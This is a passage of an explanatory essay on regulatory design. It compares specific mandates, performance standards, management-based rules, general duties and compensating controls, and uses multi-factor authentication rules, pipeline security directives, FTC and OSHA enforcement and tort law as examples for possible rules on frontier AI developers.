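# Specific Mandates, General Duties and Compensating Controls in Safety and Security Regulation, and Their Use for Advanced AI

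## The kinds of rule, and why regulators combine them

Governments impose safety and security rules on firms whose activities can harm other people, such as banks that hold customers' data or companies that run gas pipelines. Some rules name a measure the firm must take. Others state a result or a level of care and let the firm decide how to reach it. Many laws contain both kinds, and many also let a firm replace a named measure with another that is supposed to protect equally well. Lawmakers have begun to use the same approaches in rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

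Suppose a financial firm lets its employees log in from home. One provision requires the firm to use multi-factor authentication (MFA) for every remote login. Another requires it to keep "reasonable" security, and a third lets it replace MFA with something equivalent. The New York Department of Financial Services' *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) defines MFA as checking at least two of three types of proof: something the person knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a token; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. A thief who has stolen only the password therefore cannot log in.

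Two of the three provisions come almost directly from New York's rules for banks, insurers and other financial companies. *Multi-Factor Authentication*, a section of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, both requires MFA and allows a substitute for it. Since 1 November 2025, according to Chambers' *New York Tightens Cybersecurity Rules*, the requirement has applied to anyone who accesses any of a covered company's information systems, from any location. Small companies with a limited exemption need MFA only for remote access to their own systems or to outside applications, and for accounts with special privileges. The third provision, the duty of reasonable security, is of a kind common in data-protection law.

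### Four designs

Writers on regulation have produced dozens of overlapping classifications of rules. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, reduced them to two distinctions. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a National Academies report by a committee that included Coglianese, adopts his scheme. A rule can command a means (take this action) or an end (reach this result). It can also aim narrowly, at one contributor to the harm, or broadly, at the harm as a whole. The report calls these "micro" and "macro" rules. Combining the two distinctions gives four designs.

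A *specific mandate*, or prescriptive control, is a narrow rule about means. It requires a named measure, such as a particular type of valve or multi-factor authentication (MFA), so an inspector can check compliance by looking for that measure.

A *performance standard* is a narrow rule about ends, with a measurable target. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, use cars to show how it differs from a design standard. A regulator can require every new car to carry a certain type of catalytic converter, or it can limit emissions and let the maker decide how to meet the limit. They divide a performance standard into a requirement stated in words, a criterion stated in numbers, and a test that shows whether the firm has met the criterion. If any of the three is missing, an inspector has little basis for judging compliance.

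A *management-based rule* is a broad rule about means. It requires the firm to assess its risks, write a plan and follow it. It usually lists what every plan must include, such as a hazard analysis, monitoring procedures and staff training, but leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Management-based rules apply while the firm is planning, specific mandates when it acts, and performance standards when the results come out. Their leading example of management-based regulation is food safety, where US meat and poultry processors must list the hazards at every stage of production, find the points at which they can control each hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct the process when a reading exceeds the limit. Processors choose the limits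 and the equipment, and they don't need advance approval for their plans, though inspectors can later find a plan inadequate.

A *general duty*, or outcome-based duty, is a broad rule about ends that requires a result or a level of care and lets the firm choose the means. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* cites the standard American example, the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Liability for damage belongs in the same category, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them even without inspections.

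Applied to the login problem, the four designs might read as follows.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Specific mandate: use MFA for every remote login | Performance standard: in a yearly test, no hired attacker who holds a valid password may get in |
| **Broad** | Management-based rule: assess how intruders could enter, write a security plan, follow it | General duty: keep reasonable security |

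"Reasonable security" does not quite fit its cell. Some broad duties attach to the harm itself, so an oil company pays for a spill however careful it was. Under a duty of reasonable care, someone has to judge the firm's precautions. A firm that took sensible precautions has met the duty even if an exceptionally skilled intruder stole its data, and a firm that left its systems open has breached it even if nobody broke in.

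The boundaries between the cells are also blurred. Montgomery and colleagues quote an American court's remark that an order to let drivers see in the dark differs little from an order to fit lights, and add that infrared equipment might one day satisfy the first order without the second. A strict performance standard can work much like a specific mandate. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one of its engine-emission limits by nearly 90 percent in 2007, the rule was still a performance standard on paper, but most manufacturers could comply only by using catalytic converters. A specific mandate can also be loose. An order to use "monitoring technology" leaves far more open than an order to install a particular sensor.

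The usual labels do not help much in telling these rules apart. Practitioners use "performance-based" both for rules that set measurable targets and for management-based rules, which set none. Critics often call specific mandates "prescriptive", but a management-based rule is prescriptive too, since managers must manage in the way it specifies.

### The cost of writing a rule and the cost of applying it

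The choice between "use MFA" and "keep reasonable security" is partly a matter of cost, and the classic account is that of Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*. Kaplow uses both words in a special sense. A rule is a command whose content the lawmaker settles in advance. A standard receives its content later, when a court or an agency judges what somebody did. The MFA mandate is a rule in this sense and "reasonable security" is a standard. (A numerical emission limit is a rule too, despite the name "performance standard".)

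Specific rules typically cost more to create than general standards. Before requiring multi-factor authentication (MFA), the regulator has to study how intruders get in, what MFA costs, which systems cannot support it and whether something better is coming. Requiring "reasonable" security takes almost none of that work. The costs come later, because every firm must then work out what "reasonable" means for its own systems, probably with paid advice, and every court or inspector must do the same when judging past conduct.

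A little algebra shows what follows. Let a rule cost *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, and let a standard cost *S* to write and *s* to apply, with *R* greater than *S* and *r* smaller than *s*. Over *n* applications the rule is cheaper in total when

*R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, which is the same as *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose the MFA mandate costs $1 million more to prepare than a requirement of "reasonable" security, and saves $500 in advice and argument each time a firm or an inspector has to settle whether a login system complies. The mandate pays for itself after 2,000 such decisions. Thousands of firms face much the same question about remote login every year, so that number is easy to reach. Few firms have to secure two old payment systems during a merger, and the problem looks different each time, so no regulator would recover the cost of writing a rule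 for it.

The choice between the two forms therefore depends on how often cases arise and how much they vary. Where cases differ, a simple rule covers some conduct that it shouldn't and misses some that it should cover. The lawmaker can add exceptions and sub-clauses, but each takes effort to write and applies to fewer cases. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as separate from when its content is decided, since a rule fixed in advance can be simple or elaborate, and so can the reasoning a court applies afterwards.

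Firms are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires, and a standard whose content is settled only after the event cannot guide anyone who is unable to predict it. This probably explains why observers in the National Academies' case studies said that small gas-pipeline operators tended to favour specific commands, which gave certainty to companies with few engineers. Specific commands also save the regulator work. The US offshore safety agency had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 oil and gas facilities, and they carried out over 20,000 inspections a year, often several in a day, by working through a standard checklist.

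### Why regulators use several designs at once

A regulator can use more than one kind of rule in the same industry. A serious accident or break-in has many contributing causes, some common and well understood, others rare or specific to one site, and the cheapest suitable kind of rule can differ from cause to cause.

US pipeline regulation uses different kinds of rule for different hazards. Engineers understand why steel pipe corrodes, and a low-voltage current along the pipe prevents it under a wide range of conditions, so the regulator orders operators to apply one. Pipes can also split under too much pressure. The pressure a pipe can withstand depends on steel type, wall thickness and fabrication, so the regulator sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets designers choose the combination. Excavators also hit pipes, and how often they do so depends on whether the line runs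 past farms, houses or factories. The regulator therefore requires every operator to take part in a "call before you dig" system and to write a damage-prevention programme suited to its own route. Liability law supplements all of these rules.

The National Academies found such mixtures in every regime they studied, covering pipelines in the United States and Canada and offshore oil and gas in the United States, Britain and Norway. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a presentation of the findings, put the density of rules in the North Sea at about the American level, despite Britain and Norway's reputation for relying on management-based rules. The National Academies observe that management-based rules tend to accompany narrower rules aimed at particular sources of risk. The management-based rules cover whatever the narrower ones leave out, including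 dangers that arise only when several small faults combine.

A similar argument supports combining a specific mandate with a general duty. In the login example, the mandate sets a minimum that anyone can check, which is whether the firm has MFA on its remote logins. The firm cannot avoid this requirement by arguing that its passwords were unusually long. But MFA protects against stolen passwords, and an intruder may instead exploit a flaw in unpatched software, or phone the help desk and persuade an employee to reset an account. No list of mandates will name every such route, and new ones appear after the regulator has written the list. The duty of reasonable security covers the omitted routes without anyone having to amend the list first.

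The mandate in turn makes up for weaknesses of the duty. Managers may believe that the bad event will not happen to them, or they may count on insurance or bankruptcy to limit what the firm pays. When the harm exceeds the firm's assets, a penalty after the event is a poor deterrent and an even worse remedy. For this reason, the National Academies describe liability as potentially unacceptable as the only control where harm could be catastrophic. A mandate applies before the harm occurs and does not depend on the firm's own estimate of its chances. Coglianese therefore treats the general duty as a possible backstop to the other designs.

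It is less clear how much combining designs improves safety. The case studies show that regulators combine them, and why, but do not compare accident rates with and without the combination. Research on the separate designs is also thin. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, called the reasons for preferring performance-based rules largely theoretical and conjectural, despite decades of official enthusiasm for them. The argument for combining designs rests mainly on its logic and on the fact that regulators in quite different countries arrived at it.

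### Who decides what counts as equal

A mandate sometimes fits badly. An old system may not support multi-factor authentication, or a firm may have found something better. Regulators can then accept a *compensating control*, a substitute for the mandated measure that is said to give equal protection. The legal standard that the substitute must meet is the *equivalence test*. In New York, the substitute must be "reasonably equivalent or more secure".

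Montgomery and colleagues describe such clauses as a way to make a specific mandate behave more like a performance standard. The comparison is a good one, but a performance standard has a criterion and a test, and a mandate usually has neither. The author of a rule requiring MFA had to state only that firms must use it, not how much protection it gives. When a firm proposes a substitute, someone has to decide how much protection is enough and how to test for it. Suppose the firm keeps passwords alone on an old system but accepts logins only from company laptops. This stops a thief abroad who bought the password and is using another computer. It does little against one who has taken control of an employee's laptop, though many forms of MFA would also be weak there. Whether the two measures are equal depends on which attackers one considers and how likely each of them is.

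In Kaplow's terms, the clause turns part of a rule back into a standard. An inspector who used to look for MFA must now judge the firm's argument for its substitute, so the rule loses much of its advantage in speed and training for every firm that takes the option. A regulator that assesses the substitutes itself needs staff and a procedure, which the National Academies warn may be costly in a large industry with many requests. It must also decide whether the firm has to prove that its substitute is as good or the government has to prove that it is not.

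The decision to accept a substitute could lie with the regulator before the firm makes the change, with an outside assessor, with a court after something has gone wrong, or with the firm itself. New York gives it to the firm's chief information security officer, who must approve the substitute in writing and review it at least once a year. A company without such an officer cannot use a substitute. According to Greenberg Traurig (2025), the state's regulator reasoned that companies with relatively common systems should be able to turn on multi-factor authentication everywhere.

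## What specific mandates and general duties each achieve, and where each fails

A specific mandate can be no better than the measure it orders, and many good precautions make poor mandates. An inspector must be able to check whether a firm has taken the measure. The measure must protect nearly all the firms the rule covers, because the rule makes no allowance for their differences. It must also stay effective for years, because regulators are slow to amend rules. The requirement to run a low-voltage current along steel pipelines to prevent corrosion meets all three conditions. An inspector can check the current with a meter, and the chemistry of corrosion is the same everywhere and does not change over time. Specific mandates are harder to use in security because intruders constantly change their methods.

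Mandates have an advantage where disasters are rare, because safety is then hard to measure directly. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead 2002) summarises a workshop where researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies discussed this. An inspector can measure a smokestack's emissions at any moment, but a nuclear plant that has run for twenty years without a meltdown may be safe or merely lucky, so a regulator has to judge its performance from a model's predictions. One participant feared that firms would then fall into "legitimate self-delusion", interpreting their own data to make their plans look sound. Mandating a design with a good record avoids that problem. But several participants also described prescriptive rules as a possible "fig leaf", because the regulator may never have found out how much protection the design gives.

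### What multi-factor authentication achieves

For MFA, at least, researchers have measured the protection. The largest study, Microsoft's *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), examined the accounts that employers and public bodies give their staff and customers. The researchers estimated break-ins using a method that epidemiologists use for drug use, which is also under-reported. They needed an estimate because many users who discover a break-in change their password and tell nobody, and no company can review billions of accounts by hand.

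Microsoft's specialists examined the logs of a sample of suspicious-looking sessions from April to September 2022 and counted the accounts that intruders had entered. The researchers then used a random sample of all accounts to estimate what share of all the accounts intruders had entered the specialists had found, and divided the count by that share to estimate the total. The share was between 2 and 3 percent for accounts with MFA and about 0.2 percent for accounts without it.

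| Accounts | Break-ins found by reviewers | Estimated total | Share of accounts broken into |
|---|---|---|---|
| With MFA | 1,525 | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without MFA | 15,195 | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22 percent. On the raw counts it would be about 90 percent, because the table implies two groups of similar size, roughly 700 to 750 million accounts each, and the reviewers found ten times as many break-ins in the group without MFA. The rest comes from scaling the counts to reflect an estimate that reviewers had caught a far smaller share of the break-ins in that group. MFA was also not randomly assigned, and administrators who turn it on may be more careful in other ways.

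A second test in the same study is easier to interpret. Meyer and colleagues started with 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and selected 7,861 that had MFA and where attackers had demonstrably tried the stolen password. MFA stopped 98.6 percent of those attempts. It failed in 1.66 percent of cases where the code came by text message and in about 1 percent where the user had a dedicated app.

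The result also depends on the attacker. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) tested fourteen kinds of extra check, which Google triggers when a login looks suspicious, against more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts. In Google's summary for users (2019), adding a recovery phone number blocked up to 100 percent of automated bots and 99 percent of bulk phishing, but only 66 percent of targeted attacks. Someone who wants one particular person's email can keep trying after a bot would have moved on to another account, and can trick that person into handing over the code.

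Google also provides the nearest thing to a test of a mandate, because in 2021 it enrolled over 150 million people in two-step verification without waiting for them to opt in. According to Google's *Safer Internet Day 2022* (2022), compromised accounts fell by half. That is a large effect, but far short of 99 percent. Google was already challenging suspicious logins, which may explain part of the difference because it left fewer attacks for the new step to stop.

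All these figures concern single accounts, and a regulator cares about whole firms. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, matched its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. In Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the analysts divided the incident rate of firms without a measure by the rate of firms with it, so that a ratio above 1 counts in the measure's favour. MFA on remote logins scored 1.25. MFA on administrators' accounts scored 0.85 and MFA on the most sensitive data 0.84, which means that firms with those protections reported slightly more incidents than firms without them. Only firms that had all three did clearly better, with a ratio of 1.44, or about 30 percent fewer incidents. The top score, 5.58, went to automated "hardening", in which software keeps resetting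 every machine to secure settings. (That score deserves some suspicion. Since 96 percent of the firms had hardening, the comparison is with a small and probably odd minority.)

One reason for the gap between 99 percent and 30 percent is that an intruder needs only one way in, such as a login the firm left without MFA or a piece of unpatched software. Another is the quality of the data. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies of security measures and notes that Marsh McLennan's clients may be large companies that face more capable attackers. It also cites a finding that 69 percent of firms with MFA paid ransoms, against 81 percent of firms without it, although MFA does not help anyone restore locked files. Firms that adopt MFA are probably better run, which would make it look more useful than it is. Banks have the opposite effect on the figures,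 because they buy every protection and still attract more attacks than most firms.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a measure matters more than whether it has the measure, and that mandates for specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. In one survey they review, 42 percent of firms that had adopted six easy measures, including two-factor authentication, reported an attack in the past year, compared with 80 percent of other firms. A mandate can also specify how a measure must be implemented. New York's MFA rule now covers everyone who uses any of a company's systems, and that breadth of coverage is what mattered in the insurance data. Their argument does count against a mandate that a firm can satisfy by installing MFA somewhere in its systems.

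Mandates can also become outdated as attackers adapt. NetDiligence's *Ransomware Advisory Board* (2026), a summary of trends seen by forensic firms and police, warns that attackers now routinely get past weak forms of MFA, especially codes sent by text message or email. With stronger forms, such as a hardware key that responds only to the genuine website, a fake login page has nothing to steal. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* reports Marsh McLennan's later finding that 90 to 100 percent of firms have MFA, so the type now makes the difference. TechIntelPro reports 9 percent fewer breaches with phishing-resistant MFA than with the standard type. New York's definition covers both types, so either a text-message code or a hardware key can satisfy the mandate.

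### The pipeline directives

US pipeline security went from specific mandates to looser requirements within a year. In May 2021, a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast. In July, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, ordered critical operators to take a long list of specified measures, write a contingency plan, and pay for a yearly outside review of their network design. A Federal Register notice explains that TSA used an emergency power, which allowed it to issue the order without first asking for public comment.

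The operators commented afterwards, complaining that TSA had written rules suited to office computers for an industry that runs on control systems. The computers that open valves and run pumps work around the clock, often on old equipment, and a faulty update can stop the flow, so engineers test each update and wait for a planned shutdown to install it. Healey (2026), in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*, uses the directive's 15-day deadline for patching critical flaws as an example of a rule that is easy to measure and far too specific. Woods and Seymour raise a problem that applies to any industry. Attackers only ever exploit about 5 percent of known software flaws, so a firm that rushes to patch everything spends most of its effort on flaws that nobody would have used.

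TSA relaxed its requirements in two steps. In December 2021 it changed the patching deadlines for information technology systems. In July 2022 it replaced the list of measures with four outcomes, which DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023) sets out. An operator must separate its networks so that the pipeline can keep running safely if intruders get into the office systems. It must also keep unauthorised people out of critical systems, monitor those systems for threats and anomalies, and patch them "in a timely manner using a risk-based methodology" rather than within 15 days.

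The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent, calls the new version performance-based, but none of the four outcomes comes with a number or a test. TSA enforces them through a plan that each operator submits, setting out the measures it will take and the schedule. Once TSA approves the plan, the operator must carry out every measure and get approval again before changing any. In effect, each company drafts its own list of specific mandates and the regulator approves it. This fits pipelines much better than one list for all, and still gives inspectors something definite to check.

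It also takes a lot of work. TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026) estimates that about 100 respondents spend 80,231 hours a year on paperwork, including voluntary security reviews, or about 800 hours each. An agency can read 100 plans, but it could hardly do the same for the thousands of companies under New York's financial rules.

TSA has renewed the directive repeatedly, and one version took effect in May 2025, according to the security company Dragos (2025). The agency proposed a permanent regulation in November 2024 but was still relying on the mandatory directive in January 2026. It is unclear whether pipelines became more secure after 2022. DHS asserts that flexibility improves security but gives no measurements.

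### Judging whether security was reasonable

Firms under a general duty may learn only afterwards whether they did enough. The Pentagon once told its suppliers to correct flaws in their systems "in a timely manner". As Healey observes, a company could fix a flaw within a month and then face punishment because the Pentagon expected it to take a week. The same problem arises more widely with "reasonable security". Woods and Seymour cite research showing that US states have no consistent definition of it. A court or agency will usually consider how sensitive the data were, what comparable firms do, which threats were known and what a better precaution would have cost. It will also consider whether the firm obeyed any specific rule that applied, though obeying one does not always show that the firm's security was reasonable.

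The Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, tried to turn these considerations into a single test in its *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021). It adapted a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in a 1947 case about a drifting barge, in which a precaution is due if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let *B* be the burden of a set of security measures, *P* the probability of harm and *H* the size of the harm. The subscript 1 stands for the measures the firm had and 2 for the measures with the missing control added. Leaving the control out was unreasonable if

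*B*₂ − *B*₁ < (*P* × *H*)₁ − (*P* × *H*)₂.

The left side is the extra burden of the control, and the right side is the expected harm the control removes. Both sides include effects on other people, so a hospital that loses its patients' records must count what the patients suffer, not just its own legal bills.

Suppose a control costs $200,000 a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 4 percent to 1 percent. It would reduce expected harm by $300,000 a year, which is more than it costs, so omitting it was unreasonable. Now suppose the firm argues that the chance was only 2 percent to begin with. On that estimate, the control would reduce expected harm by only $100,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so omitting it was reasonable.

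The verdict changes when the starting annual chance of an incident crosses 3 percent, and a single firm can hardly tell 2 percent from 4. The firm has a 66 percent chance of going ten years without an incident if the true figure is 4 percent, and an 82 percent chance if it is 2 percent. Ten years without an incident are therefore weak evidence for either figure, and each side's expert can defend the one that suits the client. The estimate of harm matters as much. With a starting chance of 4 percent and a loss of $6 million instead of $10 million, the saving drops to $180,000 and the omission passes the test again.

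The test is still useful because it makes both sides state their numbers, so a judge can ask where the 2 percent came from. It works tolerably well where insurers have seen thousands of similar incidents, but it is much less useful for a harm that has never happened, such as a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. It also suits a judge reviewing one disputed control better than a manager choosing among forty possible controls, each of which changes how much the others would save.

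### LabMD and the limits of a vague order

A general duty can also be too vague for the regulator to enforce. Around 2005 the billing manager at LabMD, a small cancer-testing company, installed a music-sharing program on a work computer, against company policy. The program let other users see a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. A security firm found the file in 2008 and, after LabMD declined to buy its services, told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In 2016, after years of litigation, the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

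In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit threw the order out. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness had been an unfair practice, but they objected that no court could enforce the remedy. They imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of disobeying the order. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme includes some particular measure, and LabMD's expert would disagree. Since the order mentions no such measure, the judge could not find that LabMD had broken it. If the judge amended the order to add the measure, the parties would soon return to argue about another, and the court would end up managing the company's computer security.

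The decision left the duty of reasonable security in place, and the FTC could still accuse firms of breaching it. But a firm that disobeys an FTC order faces heavy penalties, so the judges thought that it must be able to tell from the order what to do. An order to "be reasonable" is too vague for that.

In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described how the agency had changed its orders, citing seven from the previous year, and named the LabMD ruling as one of the causes. The new orders still required a comprehensive programme, but they added specific safeguards that addressed the problems in the complaint, such as yearly staff training, access controls, patch management and encryption. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, and a senior officer had to certify compliance every year. Later orders were more detailed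 still. In 2022 the FTC required CafePress, an online shop that had suffered a large data breach, to replace security questions with multi-factor authentication.

The FTC and TSA started with opposite approaches but ended up with fairly similar ones, which combine required outcomes with lists of measures. The FTC added a list to the outcome it already required, while TSA replaced its original list with outcomes and now has a list in each operator's approved plan.

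### Meeting the target and causing the harm

A measurable outcome should avoid the vagueness of "reasonable", but it also gives firms a definite target, which some meet without reducing the harm. US regulators used to test truck engines in a laboratory, over a fixed pattern of speeds and loads meant to resemble city driving. Engine makers programmed their engines to pass the test but switch to a more fuel-efficient setting at steady highway speeds, where they emitted up to three times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 1998 seven manufacturers agreed to spend more than $1 billion to settle the government's claims, which covered about 1.3 million engines.

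Volkswagen later did something similar with cars. Its software recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The company evaded the American standard for seven years, until researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from some of the cars as they were driven. The standard had what a good performance standard needs, including a numerical limit and a test. Volkswagen could exploit the test because manufacturers can study the laboratory procedure in advance and program a car's software to detect it.

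New Zealand's building code gave inspectors too little to measure. Adopted in the early 1990s, it stated what buildings should achieve and left the methods to builders. It required walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness, but only in general words, so inspectors had to judge for themselves whether an unfamiliar cladding would do that. Many builders fixed flat, plaster-like cladding straight onto untreated timber frames. Rain got in behind the cladding, could not drain away, and rotted the wood, but a wall that would rot in ten years looked fine when inspectors approved it. Bennear and Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, report that the rot may have spread through tens of thousands of homes. They blame standards that covered stability and durability but not weatherproofing, which is a little too simple given the code's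 general requirement to keep water out. Part of the remedy was more specific guidance, which called for treated timber and, behind riskier claddings, a gap through which water could drain.

In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese draws a general warning from cases like these: the freedom that makes outcome rules attractive also lets firms look for the cheapest way to pass, which may do little for the rule's purpose. Outright fraud is the extreme case. A regulator can also choose too narrow an outcome. When US regulators required medicine bottles that children could not open, manufacturers made bottles that many adults could not open either, and some adults who did open them left them open. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the bottles. Coglianese advises regulators to watch closely how an industry uses its freedom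 and to expect some firms to abuse it, but does not conclude that governments should avoid outcome rules.

Firms also game specific mandates, and Coglianese concedes that any type of rule can be gamed. For example, Scott Stransky, who heads Marsh McLennan's cyber risk research, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies put MFA on some systems "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA". The insurance figures suggest that such companies gain little or nothing from it. Healey similarly complains that "checklist compliance" produces paperwork instead of security. In 2023, financial-sector representatives told the White House that their security chiefs spent 30 to 50 percent of their time on regulatory compliance.

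However, one of the two kinds of gaming is easier to catch than the other. An inspector who suspects that a firm has MFA on only half its systems can ask for a list of the systems and try to log in. Volkswagen's software was written to deceive that kind of check, so the regulator's own test kept giving the wrong result. Under a specific mandate, a failure is harder to detect when the firm has done everything the rule requires but the measure no longer works.

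## How the two layers are joined in law

A firm that takes every measure on a regulator's list can still suffer a break-in. Whether it has broken the law depends on how lawmakers connect the specific mandate to the general duty. Lawmakers may apply both in full, or let the mandate replace the duty for the matters it covers. They may also use an official code to shift the burden of proof, or protect firms from lawsuits if they follow a recognised list.

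An invented case helps to compare these arrangements. A lender uses MFA for every login. In March, the maker of its file-transfer software announces a serious flaw and releases a free fix. The lender's engineers read the announcement and do nothing. In July, an intruder uses the flaw to copy the records of 200,000 customers without logging in, so MFA has no effect.

### Both rules apply in full

New York's financial regulation has a broad layer and a narrow one. New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) requires every covered company to run a cybersecurity programme to protect its systems and data, based on its own risk assessment. This is mostly a management-based rule, although the stated aim of protecting data makes it partly a general duty. The regulation also requires specific controls, such as MFA, encryption, staff training and a yearly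 test in which specialists try to break in from outside and inside the network. The largest companies must also commission independent audits and install software that monitors their machines for suspicious activity.

The 2023 amendment moved more of the rule on multi-factor authentication (MFA) from the general duty to the specific mandate. The earlier text required MFA outright only for people entering the internal network from outside. Elsewhere, a company could choose "effective controls" based on its risk assessment, and MFA was one option. The amendment deleted the reference to the risk assessment, so a company can no longer argue that its assessment showed no need for MFA on a particular system. Its security chief can still approve a substitute.

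By 15 April each year, the company's highest-ranking executive and its security chief must sign either a certification that the company materially complied with the regulation during the previous year or an acknowledgment that it did not. An acknowledgment must list the sections the company failed to meet and either give a timetable for repairs or confirm that they are complete. The company must keep the supporting evidence for five years. A single failure can be a violation, and so can a material failure to comply with any section for 24 hours. According to NY DFS's *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024), the original 2017 version became a model for other rules, including the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule and a model law for state insurance regulators.

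The lender would lose in New York. The regulation requires companies to fix vulnerabilities in a "timely" way, starting with the riskiest. The regulator has to prove that the lender failed to do so, which should be easy when a serious, publicised flaw stayed open for four months. Having MFA is no defence, but at most it might reduce the penalty, because the regulator must consider the company's good faith and how far its policies match recognised frameworks. The following April, the executives must also either admit the failure or certify compliance, which they may be unable to support.

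The lender's customers might also sue under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm that others wrongfully cause. Courts give more weight to breaking a specific rule than to keeping it. Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law, someone who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute aims to prevent that type of accident and to protect that class of victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se. Excuses include a reasonable attempt to comply, a confusingly presented requirement, and greater danger from obeying than from disobeying. The victim must still prove that the violation caused the harm. New York's courts treat a breach of an agency's rule, as opposed to a statute, only as evidence of negligence.

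Obeying the rule helps a firm much less. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed a fairly small set of reported decisions and found that compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive" and that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself. The second finding seems to contradict the *Restatement*, probably because the survey includes voluntary industry standards and companies' internal policies, which a firm can depart from without breaking any statute.

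The lender might argue that other lenders are just as slow to install fixes. American courts have rejected this kind of argument since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that missed storm warnings because they had no radio receivers. Some tugs carried radios at the time, but no general custom required them. Judge Learned Hand, whose cost formula the Sedona Conference later adapted, still held the owners negligent. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Custom is evidence of what is reasonable, but the court decides. A legislature's list can fall behind just as an industry's habits can, which is a good reason for courts not to treat compliance with it as a complete defense.

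One large exception is pre-emption, where a federal rule can override state tort law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked state claims that would have required the manufacturer to do something different. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, reports that many scholars regard the law on breach, compliance and pre-emption as a muddle with no coherent theory.

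### The specific rule replaces part of the duty

US workplace safety law builds a similar exception into its ordinary design. The Occupational Safety and Health Act imposes a general duty on employers concerning recognised hazards, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also issues detailed standards. Under section 1910.5(f) of Title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an employer that complies with a standard "shall be deemed to be in compliance" with the general duty, but only for the condition, practice or method that the standard covers.

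Suppose a standard requires a guard of a certain size over a saw blade. A workshop that has fitted the guard has also met its general duty for the blade, and an inspector cannot demand a bigger one. Fitting the guard does not meet the workshop's duty concerning sawdust in the air, because the standard does not cover dust. The regulation treats overlaps between standards similarly. Pulp and paper mills have their own safety standard, but the general noise limit still applies to them wherever that standard does not cover noise.

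This arrangement protects employers from surprise. In 1979 a safety specialist at the University of Florida wrote to OSHA, concerned that inspectors were basing general duty citations on voluntary industry standards. OSHA (1979) replied that it used the duty only where no specific standard applied to the hazard. A primer in the National Law Review explains that in those cases OSHA can still use voluntary guidance from engineering and fire-protection bodies to show that an industry recognises a hazard. It can also rely on what the employer itself knew or, in flagrant cases, on common sense.

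In *UAW v. General Dynamics* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an employer who knows that a standard does not protect workers from the hazard it addresses must take further measures under the general duty. This closes the worst gap, in which an employer knowingly relies on an inadequate standard, but the government has to prove what the employer knew. The rule may also discourage employers from studying whether a standard works, because learning that it doesn't would oblige them to do more.

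No such provision governs the lender's security. If a legislature adopted one that treated any firm with MFA as having reasonable security in its logins, the regulator would have to prove that the software flaw was a recognised hazard outside the MFA rule. It could do so with the manufacturer's announcement, and the lender would lose. But the result depends on how the legislature defined the MFA rule's scope. If the rule covered "unauthorised access" instead of "logins", the lender could argue that the intruder's entry fell within it, and might win.

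The provision matters more if the intruder instead phones an employee and talks them into reading out the code from a text message. The lender has complied with a mandate aimed at exactly this hazard, so it wins unless the regulator can prove the lender knew that such codes no longer kept intruders out. In New York, the regulator could still argue that the lender's programme had ignored a well-known risk.

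### A code shifts the burden of proof

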